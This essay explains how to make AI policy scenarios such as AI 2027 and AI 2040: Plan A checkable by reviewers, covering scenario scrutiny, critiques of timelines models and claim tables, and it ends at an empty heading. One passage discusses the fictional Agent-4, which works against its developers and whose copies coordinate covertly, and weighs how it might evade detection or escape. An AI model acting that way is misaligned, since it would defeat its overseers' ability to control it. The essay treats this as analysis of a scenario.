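# How to Make AI Policy Scenarios Checkable by Expert Reviewers

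## What an AI policy scenario is and what checking one means

An AI policy scenario is a story about how advanced artificial intelligence develops and how governments and companies respond. It gives years, quantities and a sequence of events, whereas an ordinary policy paper offers principles. People write scenarios mostly because advanced AI has few precedents, and because a proposal that sounds sensible in the abstract can depend on steps nobody has thought through.

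A descriptive scenario describes what its authors think is likely to happen. A prescriptive scenario describes what they think would follow if a government adopted a policy they recommend. An unlikely event is therefore a fault in a descriptive scenario, but in a prescriptive one it may be what the authors are recommending.

### Scenario planning and scenario scrutiny

A government can also use scenarios without believing any of them. Scenario planning means comparing strategies across several plausible futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, recommends it, arguing that neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have predicted the field reliably.

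The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", factors the office judged both influential and hard to foresee: how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far nations cooperate. The method dates from 2023, when the office worked with more than 70 experts and used five uncertainties. Two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Analysts checked the outcomes against one another and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office kept this approach, made job displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote the evidence. The new scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and disruption stays small,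 to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while competitors race and neglect safety.

The five futures leave out intervention by the UK government so that a department can add its own policy and see how it fares. Suppose a department is considering a retraining programme for displaced office workers. In the Augmented Growth future, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear, so the programme has jobs to train people for. In the Transformation Economy future, employers push humans out of most tasks, so there may be very few jobs to train them for. The office doesn't give a probability for either future.

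Scenario scrutiny starts from one policy proposal. The writer tries to tell a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, and sees where the story fails. The term comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, which also uses retraining as an example. In that example, AI automates all knowledge work, and office workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say whether enough such jobs exist, and how long the automated researchers need to solve robotics and take over the manual work as well. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad answer to AI of this kind. That may be right, but the conclusion holds only for AI that general, and the same programme might do well in the milder British futures.

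The AI Futures Project acknowledges that anchoring too much on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of the method, and says that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. Brookings (2020) gave a similar warning about scenarios in general. Planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to treat its first estimates as fixed.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has written one large scenario of each type. The descriptive one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and stated that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027. AI systems then design their own successors at growing speed, a process called an intelligence explosion, leading to superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the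 best human experts at virtually every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. At publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, is a prescriptive scenario. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, and four of them had also written *AI 2027*. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described the aim as slowing development so that what would otherwise take about a year takes a decade or so.

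Much of the plan concerns compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Unlike software, which can cross a border in seconds, chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Since chips differ in power, the plan measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, so a newer chip with three times the capacity counts as three. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, reports from the full text that 10,000 H100-equivalents cost about $100 million and that, in the story, the world owns 60 billion of them by 2034.

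In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal to China. China accepts because it fears both runaway AI and an American victory in the race. The two countries declare their large holdings of compute, send inspectors into each other's data centres and pause the training of new models. Most other countries join within the year. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal depends on verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm that another is keeping the agreement. Research resumes in 2030, more slowly and almost entirely in public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres there before the other could seize them. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every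 field. The parties pause again and set these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. In 2040 they hand over control and let a careful advance to superintelligence begin, ten years later than the authors would otherwise expect it.

At the 2029 fork the authors also sketch four other courses.

| Plan | Label | What happens from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
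| A | Verified Slowdown | The US and China slow down together and check on each other |
| B | Fight China | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time it gains on safety |
| C | Burn the Lead | The leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety |
| D | Race to ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Companies go on racing at nearly full speed |
| S | Shut It All Down | The US seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development |

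Plan D is roughly the present course, and the authors consider it the likeliest of the five. They find the choice between Plans A and S the closest. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, quotes their reasoning that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, which the world would enter with less safety research done.

All five plans start from the same state of the world in 2029 and vary only what the US government decides. Because this is the reverse of the Government Office for Science's design, the plans cannot be used for scenario planning. The digest's author wanted more on what happens if AI advances more slowly than the project expects, and none of the four alternatives covers that case.

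The story has 17 supplements. They include papers on verification, covert projects (AI development on undeclared compute, hidden from the parties to the deal), security, and the economy; an interactive growth model; a list of assumptions; a comparison of the five plans; and more speculative pieces on alignment and the government of space. Much of the reasoning behind the story is in these supplements, so a reviewer who reads only the story will miss it.

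### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The AI Futures Project distinguishes what it recommends from what it predicts. It recommends adopting Plan A but does not expect this to happen, and it predicts the effects that would follow adoption. The 2029 deal is therefore a stipulation, an event included in the story because the plan needs it, without a claim that it is likely. The claims about the following years are conditional predictions, meaning claims about what would happen if a stated condition were met.

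The line between stipulation and prediction is harder to follow in the text of *Plan A* than in the definition. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed passages to *Plan A*, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while every other country has to behave believably, even if that means trying to thwart America. Under that rule, every American decision after 2029 is also a stipulation. Yet some American decisions are there for realism. By 2032 the government pays each American adult $45,000 a year from fees on compute and robots, while people abroad receive $1,200 on average. Hamamoto notes that *Plan A* calls this gap a concession to political reality and does not defend it as fair, so it would be a mistake to read it as part of the recommendation. The headline date for superintelligence is also partly a storytelling choice. Alexander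 says that the jump comes soon after the handover of 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems of that year asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise drafts of Plan A, objected that readers cannot easily tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that many other readers had the same trouble, and that Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement helps patient readers, but the story itself does not mark the difference, so a reviewer has to work out whether a sentence is a prediction or a stipulation before judging it. For example, "China accepts" is a prediction that could be wrong, while "the president proposes a deal" is a stipulation that the plan's authors already consider improbable.

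### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check whether the story is internally consistent largely from the text and its supplements, and the answer can change a plan. While drafting, the AI Futures Project had the United States and China agree to a pause, then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not yet exist. It added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and that programme became one of its policy priorities. Smaller mismatches remain in the finished work. The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, while the timeline for Plan D, as Hamamoto reports it, puts it in early 2031. A discrepancy of a few months matters little here, but it could make the agreement fail if it affected the order of inspections and training runs.

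A reviewer also checks whether a scenario fits the evidence, since a consistent story can still contradict it. Plan A requires a deal between rivals to last from 2029 to 2040. Alexander cites as precedents the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Eleven years is well within that range, so the assumption is defensible but far from safe.

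Reviewers can check whether the actors would behave as the scenario describes. The AI Futures Project asks whether "the world is in equilibrium", that is, whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If some actor has not, the writer should explain why. One commenter on the project's post replied that real governments act on pride and whim, and that a single insult on television could move American policy more than any change in incentives, which is a good reason to use reviewers who know the particular governments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, takes the incentives seriously and still objects that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. One possible reply is that the scenario stipulates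 Washington's consent. Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, has said that it is good to recommend what would actually be good even to an audience that will probably not listen. Friedman's point still matters in a weaker form, because a reader deciding whether to campaign for the plan needs to know how much political difficulty the stipulation assumes away.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the story, if true, supports the policy. The AI Futures Project grants that a plausible story of success is not enough, and compares it to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client should demand a blueprint but may still reject the firm. The reviewer looks for load-bearing claims, which are those whose failure would change the conclusion about the policy, and for drawbacks that a successful ending hides. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies one such drawback.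 The world keeps building data centres during the deal, so if the deal broke down, the new race would start with far more compute and run much faster than if there had been no deal. The scenario's remedy is the data centres in Canada and Mongolia. The claim that governments really would destroy them is therefore load-bearing, although they never have to in the main story.

### Why no reviewer can confirm a scenario as true

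A scenario could pass on all four questions and still not happen, partly because the uncertainty in each step compounds. If a story has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 20). A panel could therefore be right that every step is likely, even though the story as written probably won't happen.

A panel cannot settle the matter by voting either. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and forecasters with strong records debate existential risks for months, but the two groups did not converge on AI. Forecasters usually use the rate at which similar events have happened before, and the arrival of superintelligence has no such rate. The Government Office for Science treats this kind of uncertainty as one that more data and better calculation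 cannot remove.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made AI 2027 concrete partly so that people could "evaluate years later who was right". That works for a descriptive scenario, but only partly for a prescriptive one. If the United States never adopts Plan A, nobody will observe what the plan would have done, and if it does, nobody will observe the race that the plan avoided. Events can still test the scenario's claims about the years before 2029, and a reviewer can already examine its claims about things that exist today. One of these, which Alexander reports, is an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips.

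## What numerical models leave out and how to test the rest

A scenario like Plan A needs a numerical model because how long a government has to act depends on when AI becomes dangerous. *AI 2027* came with five research supplements and its simulation code, and critics went through the timelines supplement almost line by line. The dispute that followed is a good guide to how far such a model can be trusted.

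### The timelines model in AI 2027

The model forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. It started from a trend measured by METR, a US nonprofit. METR tests AI systems on software and research tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes 80 per cent of the time. In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about twice as fast in the last year.

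The simpler of the model's two methods extended this trend. Each forecaster chose a doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months, and a horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. For the horizon, Eli Lifland chose 10 years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. They added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, then shortened the total on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. The program repeatedly drew most of its inputs at random from ranges to produce a spread of dates. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year was about 55 per cent. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, gave superhuman coders a lower probability than the main authors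 did.

The forecasters preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps. It started with an estimate of when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added estimates of the time needed to get from good test scores to real engineering work.

The simpler method's results depended heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a probability of about 45 per cent each to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by a tenth with every doubling. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months. With T at 4.5 and r at 0.9, the total stays below 45 months however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years.

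By a rough calculation, at 167 working hours to the month, going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about 10 doublings, and to Lifland's about 16. With a constant doubling time, the two thresholds are 45 and 73 months away. With a shrinking doubling time, they are 29 and 37 months away, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. The forecasters' definitions of a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80, but with the shrinking doubling time that difference changes the forecast by eight months.

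### What the critics found

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The 45-month limit depends only on T and r, so the starting horizon doesn't affect it. Another reader, Peter Johnson, ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most common date was still the middle of 2026. Johnson complained that, on these assumptions, even a starting system with almost no ability would reach advanced AI within a few years. The model also gave no range for the figure of a tenth, which mattered as much as anything else in it.

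titotal also ran the model backwards. If its formula for AI's effect on research were right, progress in 2025 would have been about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was between 3 and 30 per cent. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the curve that the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. The forecasters had typed in dates of their own, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". And a graph that circulated as AI 2027's prediction turned out not to come from any run of the model.

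These faults are in one piece of work, and its authors could fix most of them, but the shortage of data is harder to fix. METR had 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, each with a plausible story about why some points mattered more than others. The curves' dates for the superhuman coder range from mid-2026 to never. A forecaster who picks one of the six is relying on an argument about how AI works, and a reviewer should ask to see that argument.

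Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, an essay in a technology newsletter, repeats part of this critique and also accuses the forecast of "mathiness", the use of equations to make speculation look rigorous. It objects that the forecast ignores how long it takes to build chip factories, power supplies and data centres, and reduces world politics to a contest between two countries. It also cites a calculation by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, which gives the whole scenario a 0.0000000039 per cent chance if each of eight necessary conditions has a 5 per cent chance.

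The arithmetic is correct, but it proves very little because multiplying the eight figures assumes that the conditions are independent. If AI had automated research, several of the other conditions would be much more likely. The essay's confident claim that AI showed no sign of being able to do real research now looks much weaker. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which the AI model Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The essay's complaint about physical limits has held up better.

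### The replies and the model of December 2025

The authors accepted several of the errors and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, one bug in the research speed-up had by itself made the median nine months earlier. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

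They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a trend can reach infinity with finite resources only if it grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that improves at some long tasks will improve at most of them. They replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because how easily an AI's horizon doubles depends on how capable it already is.

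The reply that Johnson's test changed one input but not another that should move with it seems fair, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be a tenth shorter than the last. That figure rested on little except intuition. Lifland tried to check it by guessing how much harder it is to stretch a task from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and so on up to years, then calculating the ratio his guesses implied. He got about 0.93 between hours and weeks, and about 0.7 between weeks and years. He didn't regard this as strong evidence, and the next model used 0.92.

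The AI Futures Project answered the charge that nobody should make decisions with such a model by saying that the alternative is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is already relying on a guess about when AI will arrive, even if they never write down a number. *The practical value of flawed models*, by another reader, makes a similar argument while accepting the technical faults. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought titotal's work was valuable but too strict in places about how closely a forecast must match past data. The defenders are probably right that early dates should be taken seriously. A policy reviewer has the harder task of judging whether the policy would still work if the date moved by five years.

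The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, replaced the old model and delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about five years. With the central inputs, the date is December 2031, against January 2027 in the comparable run of the old model. The new model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then catches up with the best humans in research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and then improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, though in some runs the process stalls until more compute arrives. About two of the extra years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives, and about one from revised assumptions about time horizons. The other two come from slower growth in compute and staff, and from counting the compute that experiments use up.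 These last two changes are close to what Future Scouting had criticised. The project changed its views more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in that model and 8 in its own. Changing just one of the 33, which determines whether doublings get easier, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, from 2028 to 2049.

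In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the project added two more ways of dating it, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and treats an uplift of 20 as the sign of an automated coder. Reaching 20 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which again gives a date in 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured dates they already believed.

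### What a perfect model would still leave open

The model's inputs are quantities such as compute, the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas. None of them represents a political decision such as a Senate vote. Even if the model were perfect and everyone knew the automated coder would arrive on 1 March 2029, a president would still have to decide whether to offer China a deal, and Beijing would have to decide whether the offer was a trick. Since August the AI Futures Project has stated explicitly that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a policy like Plan A is outside the forecast by definition.

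Once somebody supplies a government's decision, a model can estimate how many months it would shift AI development. When the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could add 15 to 17 per cent or more to the cost of a leading AI data centre, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computation behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year, so the tariffs might cause a delay of only a few months. The August version of the model simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A reviewer can use it to estimate how much delay a given cap would cause, but not whether anybody would impose the cap.

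Friedman lists some of the questions the two governments would have to settle: who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects infrastructure linked to the military, and how to share the gains after a slowdown. More accurate dates would not settle any of these questions, and might make a deal harder if they showed one side that it was about to win.

Costs are easier to quantify, but cost estimates have the same gap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap by the industry's standards, but governments often reject cheap policies, and a company may object much more to the inspectors than to the cost. The odds of adoption are a matter of judgement, which can change quickly.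 Lawfare, introducing a podcast with Kokotajlo about Plan A, reported that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

### Writing the story one period at a time

Scenario scrutiny is meant to address what numerical models leave out. In their AI Futures Project essay on it, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo ask two questions and describe their own drafting. Together these amount to a procedure, though they don't set it out in numbered steps.

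The writer takes a short period, say six months, and describes where the important actors stand at the end of it, then drafts the next period. Before continuing, the writer asks the equilibrium question, which is whether any government, company or, in some stories, AI system has missed a useful move. If one has, the writer adds the move to the story, unless ignorance or a failure to coordinate explains why the actor holds back. If the new move conflicts with something in an earlier period, the writer revises that period and works forward again.

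Many of a scenario's details will be guesses. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that his team tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions, such as timelines and government involvement, and then filled in specifics that they knew to be individually unlikely. For example, they made themselves specify the AI's goals, although goals are very hard to predict. A reviewer's objection that one such detail is improbable matters little unless the plot depends on that detail.

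The verification programme that the AI Futures Project added to its own plan best illustrates the procedure. In the draft, the United States and China were to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The project had to ask what would happen next. Two countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways out of an agreement, and each has reason to suspect the other of continuing in secret. The technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, and the scenario could not simply assume it would be ready on the day of the signing.

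If the equipment must be ready when the two sides are willing to sign, somebody has to start paying for it while a deal still looks remote. The authors therefore put the programme in an earlier period and called it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American effort to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. Someone making an abstract case for a verified pause could have written many pages without noticing the order in which things had to happen.

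In this example, the story showed that the verification programme had a deadline, because the pause had to come before the superhuman coder. The timelines model supplied a date for that milestone, with a very wide margin of uncertainty. A programme started at the beginning of 2026 would have had about one year under the central run of the old model and nearly six under the new one. One year would probably limit inspectors to existing equipment, while six might allow for new hardware.

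Readers can ask the equilibrium question too, as one did about *AI 2027*. In its hopeful slowdown ending, staff at OpenBrain discover that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee locks the shared memory through which its copies coordinate. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why Agent-4 let this happen, since it could predict that it would be caught and might even read the discussions about it on the company's network. Kokotajlo called this a good objection in the exchange, which he and his colleagues published. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act out of its sight, and said that escaping the data centre would have been very risky. He also allowed that the objection might count against the slowdown ending as a whole. Any of his explanations could be true, but the ending needs at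 least one of them, so the story should have included it.

### Faults that a written story exposes

According to the essay, the exercise should expose six kinds of weakness, including inconsistency, as in the draft pause. Some proposals have too little content to be inconsistent. A call for the "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, may be what Turner and Kokotajlo call an applause light, a phrase that everyone approves of because it commits nobody to anything. To write even a page of story, its supporter would have to say which countries take part, who can switch the system off, and what happens when the members disagree. The exercise also gives supporters who have a plan a chance to present it, and the AI Futures Project says that some people who use the phrase do have one.

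A bad analogy can last a long time in an abstract argument because the labels match. The essay's example is retraining, which sounds like the answer to AI because workers displaced by past automation found new kinds of jobs, but the companies renting out general AI have every reason to offer it for the new jobs too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the jobs after superintelligence will be "very people-centric". He may be right, but a scenario writer would also have to say who would pay for those jobs.

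Other proposals don't say what happens after they succeed. Many American AI strategies aim only to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern, whom Turner and Kokotajlo quote at length, asks what comes next. Suppose the United States builds AGI first and shows the world, and China declares a national emergency and starts a programme that will catch up in a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese computers, which risks a war. It could license the technology to Beijing to placate it, which gives away what the United States raced to win. Or it could do nothing in particular and enjoy 10 per cent growth until its lead runs out. Someone who says only that America must win has not chosen among these options, and may not have realised that a choice is needed.

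Optimistic assumptions are harder to spot, because the writer often doesn't know they are there. Asking the equilibrium question can reveal those that involve an actor neglecting its own interests. For the rest, the AI Futures Project recommends testing the finished story with "what if" questions. What if alignment is much harder than expected, or the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if AI takes longer to arrive and China has time to build its own chip supply chain? The question about China is useful for testing Plan A, which works by counting chips. Chips could be harder to count if AI arrives later, because many more places might be making them by then, even though the plan would also have more of the time it needs.

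### How the background story can decide the verdict

The essay's example of a proposal that misses the main problem is AI liability laws, which make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It tests the idea in the *AI 2027* scenario, where OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to run its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives China the lead if it shuts the system down. A strict liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some reckless public releases before then, but it does little to help with this choice.

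Liability fails in this scenario largely because of the scenario's assumptions. If the main danger were instead criminals misusing AI products, and courts kept working and companies stayed solvent, a scenario about the same law could end well. Developers who expected to pay for the damage would have a good reason to build safeguards. Turner and Kokotajlo concede this, and say that part of the value of the exercise is that people can argue openly about which future is more plausible. They say their real complaint is with people who expect a race and misaligned AI and still propose liability.

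They also accept that liability might be useful as part of a larger package, and that scenario scrutiny suits grand plans best. For a modest policy, they suggest finding a story in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how far the writer had to bend the main scenario "into a pretzel" to produce it. This is sensible advice, but it lets the test's author choose the background scenario. A reviewer who wants a fairer result could have the policy's supporters choose one background and its opponents another, and see whether the verdict changes.

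Even a neutral author will tend to write a scenario with too few shocks. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could well happen. If each of these three shocks has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66 per cent. Yet a scenario that always takes the most likely next step would leave out all three, because each is less likely than not. This is a serious limitation for Plan A, whose agreement has to last through several American elections and possibly a change of leader in Beijing. The obvious remedy is to rewrite one period with a shock in it and check whether the agreement still holds.

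### When leaders ignore their incentives

The equilibrium question assumes that actors broadly pursue their interests. The commenter who brought up pride, whim and televised insults was objecting to that assumption. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses the question as a sanity check and doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't rule it out. The writer can still argue that the president will behave irrationally in exactly the way the plan requires, as long as the argument is written down for others to judge.

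This defence is reasonable, but it makes the test weaker than it first sounds. Reviewers can use the test to find steps that need explaining, but not to judge whether the explanations are good. The test will also miss a leader who wrecks an agreement that served everyone's interests, because in that case the story as written is already in equilibrium. Reviewers who know the people involved have to look for that separately.

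Another commenter on the essay raised a problem that comes before incentives, arguing that many scenarios fail because nobody in them has the authority to order or enforce a pause. Every concrete scenario involves assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them, and who is expected to comply without being forced to. Countries are not really actors in the sense the equilibrium question requires. "The United States opens its data centres to inspectors" may involve a president, a Congress, several agencies and the companies that own the buildings, and any of them may have reasons to resist. In a sentence or two, the writer can name the office that takes each decision and the legal power it would use. Role-play can also reveal the resistance, since each participant looks after the interests of one role and the author no longer controls all of them.

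A policy that passes all these tests has still met only a minimum standard, as the AI Futures Project concedes in its comparison with a builder's blueprint, and the detail that makes a story testable also makes it feel likelier than it is. Alexander still wants to use the standard to compare rival policies. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or weaker safety rules to keep up with China, he asks readers to consider whether that person has a vision of where the policy leads, and whether it is as good as Plan A. The first question is fair, but the second is less so, because the AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on its scenario, and few advocates of rival policies could do the same. A better idea might lose because nobody had written it up. Turner and Kokotajlo say that even a one-page scenario is better than none, so a reviewer comparing several policies could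 ask for one page on each, including Plan A.

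## Turning the story into claims that can be checked

*AI 2040* runs to 90 pages before its supplements, and an expert who reads it straight through will comment on whatever stands out. A claim table helps reviewers cover the scenario more evenly by listing each claim in its own row, with enough detail to judge it without reading the rest of the story. The scenario's authors should fill it in, because they know what they meant. If they haven't, two reviewers can make tables independently and send the authors the rows where they disagree.

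### Splitting and labelling a passage

The first step is to split sentences into claims that could each be wrong independently. "China accepts the deal because it fears losing the race" contains two claims, that China accepts the deal and that this fear is the reason. The second could be false even if the first is true. If China signed for some other reason, it would probably care about different parts of the deal.

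Each claim then gets one of five labels: recommendation, stipulation, conditional prediction, observed fact or illustrative detail. Reviewers can check observed facts now, while illustrative details only make the scene concrete. "Governments should make AI research public" is a recommendation, and "in 2030 they do" is a stipulation.

When the label is unclear, a reviewer can ask the scenario's writers whether they would bet on the event, given what has already happened in the story. If they would, the event is a conditional prediction. If they wouldn't, it is a stipulation if the plan fails without it, or an illustrative detail if the plan works just as well without it.

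A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes a passage about 2031 that makes a surprising number of claims. By then the deal has made almost all AI research public. A Chinese company gets early results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job after release, and people all over the world notice. The method could be worth a fortune, but regulators rely on safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to release), which depend on pre-release tests. Chinese regulators are content, American regulators want a ban, and the US president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

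| No. | Claim | Label | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning in 2031 | Illustrative detail | Nothing; any risky discovery would do |
| 2 | Outsiders quickly notice the discovery | Conditional prediction | Experts missing important changes in research they can read in full |
| 3 | Learning after release would invalidate the safety cases | Conditional prediction | A safety test that still works on a model that keeps learning |
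| 4 | American regulators object and Chinese regulators don't | Illustrative detail | Nothing; the two could swap places |
| 5 | The president presses for a ban | Stipulation | Nothing; ask what happens if he doesn't |
| 6 | Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries | Conditional prediction | Chinese refusals of similar mutual limits |
| 7 | Every country bans what most nations, weighted by bargaining clout, consider unsafe | Conditional prediction | A powerful state continuing a practice that most others oppose |

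The passage also depends on an unstated eighth claim, that inspectors could tell if a company broke the ban. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A the data centres that serve customers stay private, and that limits on the connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. But an AI that learns on the job learns while it serves customers, so the forbidden training would happen in those private data centres. Somebody could start testing now whether slow connections would prevent it. A reader could easily miss this question because the scene ends when the two leaders agree.

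### Filling in the rest of the row

The labels tell reviewers how to treat a claim, but reviewers need several more columns to judge it. Claim 2 might look like this with every column filled in.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Outside experts notice a risky new training method soon after a company starts using it |
| Label | Conditional prediction, if almost all AI research is public |
| Actor | Companies, nonprofits and regulators in other countries |
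| Date | 2031 |
| Range | One to eight weeks (a reviewer's proposal, since the story has only "quickly") |
| Source | The authors' judgement |
| Confidence | A probability from the authors, assuming the dependencies hold |
| Dependencies | Companies publish enough detail; enough qualified people read it |
| Refuting evidence | A trial in which experts receive complete research logs and miss a dangerous change planted in them |
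| Expertise needed | Machine-learning researchers and auditors |

The range is the entry authors are most likely to leave out. Replacing "quickly" with "within eight weeks" makes it possible for a claim to turn out wrong. The source column shows whether an entry comes from a measurement, a model's output or a guess. An honest table for a scenario set in the 2030s will contain many guesses, which is acceptable as long as nobody mistakes them for data. The expertise column helps whoever sends out the rows choose reviewers. Claim 3 needs someone who evaluates AI systems, claim 6 needs someone who studies the Chinese leadership, and very few people could judge both.

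The table also needs a date and a version number. Hamamoto found revisions to *AI 2040* as late as 23 September 2026, more than two months after publication, so two reviewers could easily be checking different figures.

### What labels would and would not fix

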